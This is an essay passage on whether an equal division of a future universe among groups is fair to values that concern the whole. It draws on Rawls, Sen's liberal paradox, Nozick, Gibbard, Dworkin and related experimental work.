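All of these experiments leave out harm to third parties, which is what people most often object to in other groups' conduct. A Chooser who takes €4 today hurts only himself. Someone who would never interfere with that choice might still want to stop him from keeping slaves or caging hens. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how many people would object to what happens in other domains.

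These results may also overstate how much people mind, because participants paid nothing to interfere. Ambuehl and colleagues did ask Architects to weigh restrictions against changes in the Chooser's pay. On average, Architects who had withheld something treated the restriction as worth about five cents to the Chooser, though this measure was noisy. That is very little compared with a payment of €15, but even a mild dislike can matter more to a very small group than its own share.

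### Moral conviction and distance

People may feel differently when they consider an issue a matter of right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues study this by asking people how far their position on an issue, such as abortion, reflects their core moral beliefs. They have found that people with strong moral convictions want more social and physical distance from those who disagree, and are less willing to befriend an opponent or even shop at an opponent's store. Groups divided over such an issue also find it harder to agree on a procedure for settling it.

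This research is often taken as evidence of intolerance, and on Earth it probably is. But a settlement that gives each group its own domain offers the distance these people want, so those who can't bear to live next door to their opponents could be among its strongest supporters.

But people also tend to think their moral convictions apply to everyone, wherever they live. Someone who believes that abortion is murder doesn't usually believe that it stops being murder a thousand miles away. The same person often wants to live far from her opponents and believes in a universal rule, so measuring how much she wants distance doesn't show how much she would still mind what they do once they were far away. Moral conviction doesn't always favour interference, however, since a person can be just as convinced that everyone has a right to decide for themselves.

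Distance would also remove objections that depend on spillovers, the effects of one group's domain on another's. Suppose a man wants drugs banned in the next town because he fears that addicts will rob his house and that his son will copy them. His neighbour wants the same ban because she thinks addiction degrades the addict. An opinion poll would record both as wanting to control how others live. If the town were in another galaxy, he might have no objection left, but she would object just as much. Polls about drugs, sexual behaviour or religious practice rarely distinguish between these two kinds of motive, so they can't show how many meddling preferences would remain if the universe were divided.

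A better survey would describe a practice in a place the respondent will never visit, among people who will never affect her, and ask what she would give up to end it. It would also vary whether the people involved had consented. The Cologne questions about a neighbouring country come closest, but they concerned alcohol and loans, and respondents gave up nothing.

### Would wealth and reflection change the mix?

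Even a perfect survey would measure only people's current values, which may change. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, conjectures that a technologically advanced society would contain many more people whose values are *linear in resources*, so that twice the resources produce twice the value, and who care about the far future as much as the present. Few people hold such values now, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. The essay suggests that these values might spread because reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could lead people to adopt them, and because great wealth could lead people to act on linear preferences they already have.

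The argument from wealth doesn't require anybody's values to change. Suppose a woman spends c on her own comfort and g on a cause, and her utility is

100 · ln(c) + g

An extra unit of comfort is worth 100/c to her, which falls as she gets more comfortable, while an extra unit for the cause is always worth 1. She therefore spends her first 100 units on comfort and everything after that on the cause. With a wealth of 50 she gives the cause nothing, so an observer couldn't tell from her spending that she had one. With 200 she gives it half, and with 10,000 she gives it 99%.

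However, the woman's cause could as easily be her own interests as an end to cruelty everywhere. Forethought points out that a person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies the way others collect stamps. This kind of greed is still parochial, so if the conjecture is right, we should expect more conflict over the size of shares, but not necessarily more objections to what happens inside them.

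But another of the essay's examples shows that selfish values aren't always parochial. Someone might want more galaxy-sized art installations than her rival has. She cares only about her own standing, but whether she gets what she wants depends on what her rival builds, so her value isn't parochial. If the rival wants the same thing, no division can satisfy them both.

Forethought also makes an admittedly rough guess at how common altruists would be among people with linear values, who always want more. If one person in N is altruistic, perhaps 10 in N of those with linear values would be. With N = 100, altruists would make up 1% of everybody and 10% of people with linear values. People who aren't altruists can also care about the whole. For example, a religious movement might want every galaxy to worship its god, whether or not that would benefit anyone.

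Reflection seems more likely than wealth to produce values about the whole. A person who already thinks cruelty to animals is bad at home may, after enough thought, find no reason why it should be less bad elsewhere. But reflection could also persuade her that other people's way of life is none of her business, and she may not want to follow her reflections wherever they lead. In an example from Forethought, someone is buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of ethical thought, the buyer might no longer be able to justify caring more about the partner than about anyone else, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. According to the essay, most people today would probably dismiss this kind of reflection as confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find the person they would become undesirably alien. Others might reflect only within limits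 that protect a religious or political belief they already hold.

So most people may well stay much as they are, content with their own lives, families and communities. Limited evidence on wealth gives this view some support. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Cappelen and colleagues found that richer people are slightly less universalist than poorer people in the same country, and that richer countries are, if anything, slightly less universalist too. Advanced technology would also give people many new ways to spend money on themselves.

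This evidence is limited. Billionaires' wealth is tiny compared with a galaxy, and the woman with a cause also looked selfish until her wealth passed 100. People's values can also change. Cappelen and colleagues found that people who had lived longer under democracy tended to be more universalist, even compared with others of the same age and country background. The values backed by the most wealth could also shift without anyone changing their mind, because patient people save more and may end up owning most of the wealth. But Forethought notes that patience is compatible with both selfishness and altruism, so even this wouldn't settle which came to dominate.

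No survey settles what people would want on a cosmic scale. The existing evidence makes it unlikely that everyone cares only about their own share, since a substantial minority will restrict a stranger's choice even when they gain nothing from it, and many others care about strangers' freedom. But it doesn't show that most people would be unhappy in a divided universe. Many might only slightly dislike what happens in distant shares, or seldom think about it.

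The number of people who hold a value could also be a poor guide to how most of the universe gets used. Suppose a hundred people have equal shares, and 95 of them each need only a tenth of their share to live exactly as they wish. If they give or sell the rest to the other five, those five will control 90.5% of everything. Whether the 95 remain content will then depend on how they feel about what the five do with it.

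## Is an equal share of resources fair to every kind of value?

Suppose every group has an equal share of a divided universe, and some groups hate what the others are doing. A defender of the division could answer that everyone received the same means and that fairness requires nothing more. (If the starting shares were unequal, the defender would have to justify them first.) Political philosophers have argued about this kind of answer since John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), and much of what they said also applies to shares of influence.

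### Means that suit any plan

Rawls wanted to compare how well off people are without judging their aims. He used *primary goods*, things he supposed a rational person wants "whatever else he wants". The main ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and he added a sense of one's own worth. A pianist and a missionary want different lives, but more freedom and money would usually help both. Rawls compared their situations by these goods alone, not by how much satisfaction they get from them or whose plan is more worthwhile.

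Flexible influence is close to a primary good because it is useful for almost any purpose. Both ideas also suit people who don't know what they want. The humans Christiano describes have not worked it out yet, and Rawls stipulates that the people who choose the rules of society in his theory don't know.

They choose in an imaginary situation called the *original position*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these people, whom Rawls calls the parties, know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics. But a "veil of ignorance" hides their own talents, social position and conception of the good, which is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. The parties therefore can't tailor the rules to suit themselves.

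Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The liberties take priority, so a society that can secure them may not give some of them up to get richer.

### Does Rawls assume that people care only about their own share?

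Rawls also stipulated that the parties are *mutually disinterested*: they take no interest in one another's interests. He denied that this makes them egoists, which is close to denying that their values are parochial. They may care about third parties, and they must allow that their spiritual aims may conflict, as those of rival religions do. When the veil lifts, one of them may discover that she wants the whole world to share her faith.

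Mutual disinterest therefore describes how the parties choose, and people in the resulting society may care about each other a great deal. However, the parties compare principles only by the primary goods each one secures, which leaves out part of what is at stake for someone whose values concern the whole.

Imagine ten groups that each hold a tenth of the world. Two of them practise a religious rite that three others abhor. Every group gets 0.10 from its own domain if it can use the domain as it likes, but the two practising groups get nothing from theirs if a worldwide rule forbids the rite. The three objecting groups value land used for the rite at −a per unit, so each of them loses 0.20a while the rite continues. Would someone who didn't know which group she belonged to want a ban? It depends on what she counts:

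- If she gives herself an equal chance of being in each group, a ban costs her 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 on average and saves her 0.3 × 0.20a = 0.06a. She wants the ban if a is more than one third.
- If she considers only the worst position she could be in, she compares 0 with a ban to 0.10 − 0.20a without one. She wants the ban if a is more than one half.
- If she counts only primary goods, a ban takes a liberty away from everyone and gives nobody more wealth or opportunity. She rejects it however large a is.

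Rawls's parties reason in the last of these ways. This protects the two practising groups from being outvoted by people who are disgusted by the rite, which seems right if the rite is singing hymns. Rawls also had a practical reason for making the parties mutually disinterested. If they were benevolent and knew all about each other, we would have to know how strong their benevolence was, and he thought no definite theory could be worked out on that basis.

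But a reader who thinks the rite is a grave wrong will find it odd that a has no effect. Whether she has a complaint depends on what happens in the rite and to whom.

### A desire that has no claim

Rawls considered someone who enjoys seeing others have less liberty than he has. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total satisfaction, has to count this enjoyment, even if other people's losses outweigh it. In Rawls's view, such a person "has no claim whatever to this enjoyment", because satisfying it would violate a principle that he himself would have agreed to in the original position. (Ronald Dworkin later raised a related objection to counting "external preferences", which are preferences about what other people get.)

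The same reasoning rules out some complaints about a divided universe. A group that wants its neighbours to silence their dissidents can't object that the settlement leaves it unsatisfied. An abolitionist also cares about what happens in other domains, but she wants the people there to have equal liberty. Rawls's test is whether satisfying a desire would require an injustice, regardless of which domain the desire concerns. A slave-owner fails this test even if he has no interest in what anybody does outside his own domain.

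So Rawls offers doubtful support for letting each group do exactly as it likes in its own domain. If the inhabitants of all the domains belonged to one society, his first principle would require every domain to guarantee all its inhabitants the same minimum set of liberties. An equal division of resources among groups does not guarantee those liberties to the individuals inside each group.

However, the test doesn't settle the case of the hens. Rawls wrote that his theory leaves out how people should treat animals and the rest of nature, questions he called "of the first importance" but put aside. His theory therefore gives no grounds for accepting or dismissing the woman's objection to caged hens in other people's gardens, or Group C's objection to arenas where animals fight to the death.

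### Plans that need a certain society around them

The parties in the original position all prefer more primary goods to fewer. Kis points out in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that this stipulation implies the goods are neutral. Two articles from 1973 argued that the goods are not neutral.

Thomas Nagel argued in "Rawls on Justice" that primary goods are not equally useful for every conception of the good. They are very useful to people who want to follow their own path without interference, but less useful to someone who believes that people can live well only in a certain kind of society, such as one with particular economic relations or one that works together to develop the higher human capacities. As Adrian Piper summarizes the argument in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, the parties might find when the veil of ignorance lifts that they have committed themselves to arrangements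 that go against their deepest convictions.

Adina Schwartz made a similar objection about wealth in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973). If the parties assume that more wealth is better, they will help to create a society based on that preference. A party who turned out to be a socialist would find such a society unacceptable. A larger income would not help her, because it can't buy her a society in which people care less about income.

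Piper noticed that these objections assume the parties are people with memories and regrets, who will later live in the society they have chosen. Rawls called the parties "theoretically defined individuals", so perhaps nobody ever discovers that she has made a terrible bargain. But the objection doesn't depend on this assumption, because actual socialists can ask why they should accept rules that suit other people's plans better than theirs.

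Dividing the universe would answer part of Nagel's and Schwartz's objection. In a single society, the socialist has to live among people who don't share her aims. A group with its own galaxy could build the whole society its members believe in, if enough people wanted to join. Someone who needs a particular kind of community might therefore be better off with a share of the universe than with the rights of a citizen in Rawls's society. But having their own galaxy would not be enough for someone whose conception of the good requires everyone to live in a certain way.

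Flexible influence is useful for most purposes, but it also creates a problem for groups that want to live without it. Suppose an order of ascetics believes that accumulating power corrupts people. To keep its share in a competitive world, it may have to accumulate power as fast as everyone else, which it believes would corrupt its own members.

### Rawls's reply

Rawls answered these criticisms in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He did not claim that primary goods serve every conception of the good equally well. He was concerned with fairness to persons, who can form and revise their aims, and he did not think conceptions of the good had a separate claim to equal treatment.

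He also thought his critics had read too much individualism into the idea of wealth. By wealth he meant control over useful things, which a church or a commune can have as well as an individual. Nobody has to take more wealth than she wants. People who want a communal life can pool what they have and live together, since everyone is free to form associations.

Rawls doubted whether a way of life was viable, and whether anyone should regret its passing, if it died out where people were free to leave it and its followers had to tolerate everyone else. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he wrote that it is neither possible nor desirable to let everyone pursue their final ends, whatever they are, since some people may want to oppress others as an end in itself. He thought it was enough for a society to have room for a wide enough range of worthwhile lives.

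This reply works well for the commune but less well for people whose aims lie outside their own domain. Ten people who want to protect hens can combine their gardens into one large sanctuary, but just as many hens will live in cages outside it.

The test of survival also suits some aims better than others. A monastic life succeeds if people go on living it, so it is reasonable to ask whether it survives under free institutions. But a society of abolitionists could grow and prosper for thousands of years while slavery continued in the next galaxy, so its survival would be very little evidence that it had achieved its aim.

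Rawls's point about persons is harder to answer. If the abolitionist complained only that her conception of the good had done less well than someone else's, Rawls could reply that nobody promised it success. But she can also complain as a person, by asking whether she has good reason to accept the terms.

### Neutral in aim and uneven in effect

Rawls returned to these questions in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), where he denied that his theory was arbitrarily biased towards individualism. He distinguished three things that people might mean when they call a political arrangement neutral:

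- *Neutrality of procedure* means that one can justify the procedure without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to very thin ones such as impartiality.
- *Neutrality of aim* means that nobody designed the institutions to favour a particular view of how to live.
- *Neutrality of effect* means that the institutions don't in fact help any such view to gain or lose followers.

Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim, and only between views compatible with justice. His principles of justice are too substantive for neutrality of procedure, and he thought neutrality of effect was impossible. Brian Feltham notes in *Value Engaged* that it is widely accepted that no political institutions could affect every conception of the good in precisely the same way, or make them all equally easy to pursue.

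Someone could defend a division of the universe in the same way, admitting that it suits rose-growers better than opponents of cages but saying that this was never its purpose. Whether the division is neutral in aim depends on his reason for drawing the borders. If his reason is that what happens in another group's domain is nobody else's business, he takes sides against the opponent of cages, because she denies exactly that. He might instead argue that nobody has found other terms that all the groups can live with. This reason does not take sides, and she might accept it even though she hates the result. Rawls later hoped for something similar, that people with different doctrines could each endorse the same political terms for reasons of their own.

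People can also be given equal means in more than one way. Suppose a hundred groups have equal numbers of hens, and 51 of the groups oppose cages. If each group controls an equal domain, 51% of the hens go free. If each group instead gets one vote on rules for the whole world, the 51 can free all the hens, and the other 49 lose some control over what happens in their own domains. Both arrangements treat the groups equally, but the first favours parochial values and the second favours values about the whole world.

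Pointing out that everyone got the same means doesn't show that those means should be domains. Rawls's primary goods include political liberties as well as income and wealth, so his citizens get a say in common rules in addition to a share of their own.

Perfect neutrality of effect is impossible, but this may be a weaker defence than it seems. If two settlements keep the peace equally well and one disappoints far fewer groups, the fact that neither is perfectly neutral is no reason to ignore the difference.

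### Expensive tastes and moral convictions

Defenders of equal shares can also answer that people are responsible for their own aims. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls imagined two people with equal incomes. One is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls didn't think the second person should get more, despite being less satisfied. People have some part in forming their own tastes. The person who likes beans has presumably adjusted her tastes to the income she could expect, and it would be unfair to give her less because somebody else lacked foresight or self-discipline.

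Rawls called this a social division of responsibility. Society guarantees the basic liberties and a fair share of the other primary goods, and individuals and associations adapt their aims to what they can expect. He noted that this makes sense only if people can revise their aims, there is a workable public measure of what each person has, and people accept this view of their responsibility.

He applied the same principle to strong convictions. He held that "strong feelings and zealous aspirations" do not in themselves give anyone a claim to resources or to institutions designed around them. The strength of a desire doesn't show that others should satisfy it, just as the strength of a belief doesn't show that it is true. His example was religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly people oppose each other's religions. Ignoring intensity also removes the incentive for groups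 to exaggerate their objections.

However, one difference between a moral conviction and a taste for wine is that a larger income would satisfy the wine-lover, while a larger share may do very little for someone whose values concern the whole universe. Group C was still worse off than in an empty universe after taking over all of A's land, because B's arenas are on B's land, where C's resources have no effect.

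This would change if B were willing to close its arenas for a price. C's aim would then be expensive rather than out of reach, and the comparison with wine would be much closer. Rawls regarded any agreement to waive basic liberties as void, but running an arena is not on his list of those liberties, so his rule would not prevent B from selling. For C, the right to spend its share on changing what others do could be worth more than a bigger share.

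Aims also differ in what it means to revise them. In *The Diversity of Goods* (1982), Charles Taylor separated ordinary goals, such as wealth and comfort, from what he called higher goals. Nobody criticises a person merely for not wanting to be rich. But people who see a goal as higher think that everyone ought to care about it, so a sincere lack of interest is no excuse. Taylor imagined a man who saw no distinction between his concern for his garden flowers and his concern for starving refugees, and who helped either one only as far as he felt interested at the time. Most people would find this alarming.

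Asking an abolitionist to adjust her aims to her share is asking her to become rather like this man. She might manage it, and she would probably be happier. But by her present standards she would be a worse person, and the slaves would be no better off. A pill that made the wine-lover enjoy beans would solve his problem, but a pill that stopped the abolitionist from caring about slavery would not solve hers, because her complaint is about slavery rather than her own distress.

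But an inquisitor could say the same about heresy. He too believes that everyone ought to share his goal, and he would refuse the pill for the same reason. If deep conviction entitled the abolitionist to a say over other domains, it would entitle the inquisitor to one too. Rawls therefore seems right that conviction alone gives nobody a claim. The two differ in that the abolitionist wants other people to have equal liberty and the inquisitor wants to take it from them. In Rawls's theory, the abolitionist's goal is met because the slaves themselves have a claim to equal liberty, which would be just as strong if nobody outside their domain had ever heard of them.

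This works for slavery because Rawls's theory already includes the slaves among those who have claims. People disagree about whether hens have claims too. Some groups think that an animal's suffering gives it a claim against its owner, while others think that how a man keeps his hens is his own affair. Telling the first groups to take responsibility for their ends assumes that hens have no claim, and banning cages everywhere assumes that they do.

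## Can each group rule its own domain when others care what happens there?

Whether or not hens have claims, somebody has to decide if they can be kept in cages. Share-preserving pluralism leaves that decision to the owner of each domain. One might add a safeguard that the settlement should bring about a different outcome if everyone, owners included, would prefer it. Nobody would object when the safeguard was used, but in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule can always respect both private decisions and unanimous preferences if people may have any preferences at all.

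### The prude, the lewd man and the book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules that start from each person's ranking of the possible outcomes and work out which of any two outcomes is better for society. He set three conditions:

- The rule works for any preferences people might have, as long as each person's own ranking is consistent.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher too. Economists call this the Pareto principle, which explains the word "Paretian" in the title.
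- At least two people each decide one private matter. For each of them there is a pair of outcomes that society always ranks the way that person does.

Sen proved that any rule meeting all three will sometimes rank outcomes in a circle, so that society has no best outcome to choose.

Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people once considered obscene.

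| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd have it, because he thinks that is less dangerous. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort more. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage that says of Lewd that "his desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

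What a man reads is his own business, so each of them should decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. The circle then takes three steps:

1. Compare "Lewd reads it" with "nobody reads it". The only difference is what Lewd does, and he prefers to read. So society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
2. Compare "nobody reads it" with "Prude reads it". This is Prude's business, and he prefers not to read. So society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
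3. Compare "Prude reads it" with "Lewd reads it". Both men prefer the first. So society ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it".

Each outcome is now worse than some other. If Lewd reads the book, society has ignored a unanimous wish. If nobody reads it, society has overruled Lewd about his own reading, and if Prude reads it, society has overruled Prude about his.

The same thing can happen with any two private matters. Suppose Ruth decides between outcomes a and b, and Tom decides between c and d. Ruth's ranking, from best to worst, is d, a, b, c. Tom's is b, c, d, a. Everyone, including Ruth and Tom, prefers b to c and d to a. Society must then rank a above b because Ruth does, b above c because everyone does, c above d because Tom does, and d above a because everyone does, which is again a circle.

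The same trouble can arise when each man has his own copy of the book, as Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*. Lewd wants to read, and wants Prude to read too if he does. Prude wants neither of them to read, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read as well, so that he knows what Lewd has been exposed to. If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, even though both wanted Prude to read if Lewd did.

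Dietrich and List also proved a version of the result for groups, which is closer to the case of a divided universe. It holds even if each group may decide its private matter only when all its members agree. So the conflict remains even when domains belong to harmonious communities, and it isn't caused by giving individuals too much power.

The theorem poses a problem for the hope that began with strategy-stealing. Christiano expected powerful groups to reach an efficient outcome eventually, and share-preserving pluralism also lets each group rule its own domain. Sen showed that a settlement can't guarantee both efficiency and this control unless we can assume something about what the groups want.

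### Caring more about the other person's business

Prude and Lewd each care more about the other's reading than about their own. Julian Blau used this observation in "Liberal Values and Independence" (1975) to propose a solution to Sen's liberal paradox.

Ruth is *meddlesome* in Blau's sense if she ranks Tom's two options the opposite way from Tom, and her own two options lie between them in her ranking. (One end of her pair may coincide with an end of his, as happens with the book.) She ranks d first and c last, with a and b in between, so the step from c to d matters more to her than the step from b to a. Her ranking alone shows this, without any measure of how strongly she feels.

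Blau showed that in a society of two people who each decide one such matter, private rights and unanimity can conflict only if both people are meddlesome. A circle has to include both private decisions, because if it included only Ruth's, every step would follow her own ranking, and a consistent ranking can't go in a circle. The unanimous steps then require Ruth to prefer d to a and b to c, which puts her own pair inside Tom's in her ranking. The same steps put Tom's pair inside hers in his ranking, so both are meddlesome.

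Blau's condition is the closest formal parallel to assuming parochial values, but it requires much less. If Ruth's values were purely parochial, she would have no preference about Tom's affairs. Blau allows her to object to what Tom does, provided that she cares more about her own affairs, and only one of the two has to meet this condition.

However, a settlement can pass this test and still work badly. Group B, which runs the arenas that C hates, has no interest in what C does. Only C is meddlesome, so private rights don't conflict with unanimity. B may open its arenas, and there is no unanimous wish to close them because B likes them. C's utility is still −1.40. Sen's theorem and Blau's answer are about cases where everybody would welcome a change, which excludes the case of an abolitionist facing a contented slave-owner.

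Blau's criterion also compares how much people care about things, regardless of what those things are. An abolitionist who cares more about slavery next door than about the colour of her own curtains counts as meddlesome, just as Prude does.

His result doesn't extend to three people either. Suppose three sects each have a rite that the other two consider blasphemous. Performing its own rite is worth 3 to each sect, and each of the others' rites costs it 2. No sect cares as much about another's rite as about its own, so none is meddlesome in Blau's sense. Whatever the others do, a sect gains 3 by performing its rite, so all three perform them, and each ends up with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. All three would prefer that nobody performed any rite, which would leave each with 0, but that would mean overruling each sect about its own worship.

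The more sects there are, the less each has to mind another's rite for everyone to prefer a world without rites. With n sects, this happens when (n − 1) times the disvalue of one foreign rite exceeds the value of one's own. If one's own rite is worth 3, the disvalue must exceed 3 with two sects, which is Blau's condition, but only 0.03 with 101 sects. A pluralist settlement would probably have many groups, so checking that nobody cares more about a neighbour's domain than her own would not be enough.

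The problem also doesn't require anyone to dislike anything. Each of the million galaxy owners cared far more about her own galaxy than about any other, but they all still lost out when each did as she liked.

### One tolerant person is enough

Dietrich and List found another condition that removes the contradiction, this time for any number of people. It is enough for one member of society to be *empathetic*, by which they mean that he wants for others, in their private affairs, whatever they want for themselves. He then accepts every private decision, and he also accepts whatever everyone accepts, since he is one of them. So everything the rule requires is among his wishes, and if those are consistent, the rule's requirements are too.

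It also works if one person is *tolerant*, meaning that his wishes are compatible with whatever others decide about their private affairs. Tolerance is close to having parochial values, though a tolerant person may still care about the whole in ways that no private decision could frustrate.

But this should not reassure us much. If the three sects are joined by a hermit who is happy for everyone to worship as they please, the wish to be rid of all the rites is no longer unanimous. That removes the conflict between the two principles, but it leaves each sect exactly as unhappy as before.

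Dietrich and List also considered keeping private matters apart. If everyone lived on their own Robinson Crusoe island, and decisions on one island had no bearing on the others, one could respect every right and every unanimous wish. They thought such cases rare. The separation they had in mind is logical, and even the distance between galaxies doesn't provide it, because a value about the whole can connect places that have no physical effect on each other. Suppose two people each own an island at opposite ends of an ocean. Each wants a harbour on her own island, but both want at least one island to stay wild. If both build, they frustrate a wish they share, though neither will ever see the other's harbour.

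### Rights as limits on what anyone may choose

Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, thought Sen had misunderstood what a right is. His book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) opens with the claim that "there are things no person or group may do" to individuals without violating their rights. On his view, Lewd's right to read removes the matter from society's choice, rather than making society rank his reading above his not reading. People exercise their rights as they wish, which fixes some features of the world, and any collective choice is among the possibilities that remain.

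This breaks the circle because Lewd decides to read the book and Prude decides not to, which leaves nothing for society to rank. It also fits how people usually talk about rights. Lewd's neighbours can agree that he would do better to read something else and that the choice is his, without having to claim that society is better off when he reads the book.

Nozick's account supports the idea that a divided universe is coherent. Giving a group a domain means specifying who decides there, and an abolitionist can accept that someone has the legal power to decide without conceding that the decisions are good.

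But Sen pointed out in later work that the loss remains. Lewd still ends up with the book when both men would have preferred Prude to have it, and the sects still get −1 each. Someone who holds Nozick's view can answer that people have used their rights and were never promised an efficient result. That answer is reasonable when only a novel is at stake, but it is harder to defend when a million galaxy owners could all have had a thousand times as much of what they value.

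Everything also depends on which limits one starts with. If each group's rights include doing as it likes to the people and animals in its domain, C has no more to say about B's arenas than Prude has about Lewd's reading. If the slaves in a domain have rights of their own, nobody may enslave them, and how many people object elsewhere is irrelevant. Nozick gave rights to individuals, so his view supports the slave against the domain's owner. However, he also believed that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, and someone who wants no slaves anywhere would not be satisfied with that. (Nozick's own plan for many separate communities is a further part of his theory.)

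### Letting the two make a deal

If both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, perhaps they should agree to that. Prude promises to read it, Lewd promises not to, and each uses his freedom to get an outcome he prefers. Prude's first choice, though, is for nobody to read the book, and he accepts the bargain only because Lewd would otherwise read it. The passage on Crooked Timber therefore overstates their agreement when it calls this outcome their "joint first preference".

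This is also why the bargain may not hold. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather not read it, and if Lewd learned that Prude was only pretending to, he would want the book back. Sen objected that enforcing such a contract would be alarming from a liberal point of view, since somebody would have to check that Prude was reading. People can keep promises without being checked on, and two men who meet every week have reasons to, but groups in different galaxies might have fewer. If B closed its arenas in return for payment, for instance, C would want to know that they had stayed closed.

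Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 to build something like the bargain into the rules. In his system, people can lose a right because of their own preferences. A person loses his right to one outcome over a second if using it would let others, through their own rights or through unanimous wishes, bring about a third outcome that he likes no better than the second. Prude has a right to leave the book unread, but if he uses it, Lewd will read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude therefore loses the right and reads the book.

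Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, found two problems with this. One is that the result can depend on an outcome that nobody chooses. If the only possibilities were that Prude reads the book or nobody does, Prude's right would prevail and nobody would read it. If Lewd reading it were also possible, society would choose that Prude reads it instead. Karni thought that if such choices are supposed to be just, then what counts as just depends on which other options are available.

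His other criticism is that people can gain by lying about what they want. He showed this with Gibbard's story of Edwin, Angelina and a judge. Edwin's first choice is for both him and Angelina to stay single, his second is to marry her, and his last is for her to marry the judge. Angelina's first choice is to marry Edwin, her second is for both of them to stay single, and her last is to marry the judge. Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry Angelina, and she has a right to marry the judge, who is willing.

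- If both are honest, Edwin uses his right and they both stay single.
- Suppose Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. If Edwin insists on staying single, she can now marry the judge, which he would hate. Under Gibbard's rule he therefore waives his right, and he marries her. She gets her first choice.
- Edwin can bluff in return by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. The rule no longer takes his right away. Unless Angelina drops her own pretence, she marries the judge, which is the outcome both of them like least.

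Karni concluded that the result depends on people's characters, how much they know and how they negotiate. He doubted that an outcome resting on threats, counter-threats and cheating could be called just. His criticism applies to any settlement that adjusts a group's rights according to what its neighbours claim to want. It doesn't apply to every contract, because people who trade openly can sometimes verify what they are getting.

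### Leaving some preferences out

Sen preferred to weaken the rule that a unanimous preference must prevail. Dietrich and List explain that one can defend overruling a unanimous wish if the motives behind it disregard other people's rights. Sen also noticed that people may not want all their preferences to count. Prude might wish that Lewd would read something better but think that this wish gives society no reason to stop him. If Prude asks society to ignore the wish, the preference for Prude to read the book is no longer unanimous.

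Many people would not willingly withdraw a preference in this way, especially one they regard as a matter of right and wrong. Some philosophers have therefore argued that society should ignore certain preferences whether or not the people who hold them agree.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He called a preference *personal* if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and *external* if it is about which goods or opportunities other people should have. Lewd's wish to read is personal, and Prude's wish that Lewd not read is external. Utilitarians claim to treat people as equals because they count everyone's preferences equally. Dworkin argued that they fail if they count external preferences, because some people's interests then count twice.

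One of his examples is a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 would use neither, but they admire athletes and want the town to build the pool.

- Counting only personal preferences, the theatre wins by 50 to 40.
- Counting external preferences as well, the pool wins by 60 to 50.

The playgoers lose although more people want to use a theatre than a pool. Each swimmer's wish has counted as one and a half because other people approve of swimmers. The numbers would be the same if the 20 had no interest in athletes and wanted the pool because they thought theatres immoral. So Dworkin's objection applies to admiration as well as disapproval.

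Dworkin recognised that the two kinds of preference are often hard to separate. A white student's preference for white classmates seems to be about his own life, but Dworkin thought that in nearly all cases the student would have it only because of what he believed about black people. Similarly, if somebody feels sick whenever she thinks about a distant arena, the nausea is her own, but she feels it because of her view about how others should behave. A settlement that ignored her view but counted her nausea would exclude very little.

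A government can't tell from a ballot why someone voted as they did, so it can't simply subtract the external preferences. Dworkin proposed giving people rights that protect them from the kinds of decision that external preferences are most likely to sway. In a divided universe, a group's right to rule its own domain could be such a right. It would protect the three sects from each other and B's arenas from C.

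John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, wanted to exclude fewer preferences. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) he argued that we should leave out all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it would make no sense to ask people to help a sadist hurt somebody. For Harsanyi, the sadist still belongs to the moral community, and his other preferences, such as those for food, company and music, count as much as anyone else's.

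The two proposals differ most over whether to count people's kind wishes for others. If a mother wants a stranger's child to get an education, Harsanyi counts her wish, while Dworkin's argument excludes it.

### Does anything get counted twice?

In "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), H. L. A. Hart criticised Dworkin's double-counting argument. He denied that anyone counts twice. When the pool wins by 60 to 50, each of the town's 110 people has counted once, including the 20 admirers of athletes who supported the swimmers. If anything is unequal, it is leaving the admirers out, since they would then count for nothing.

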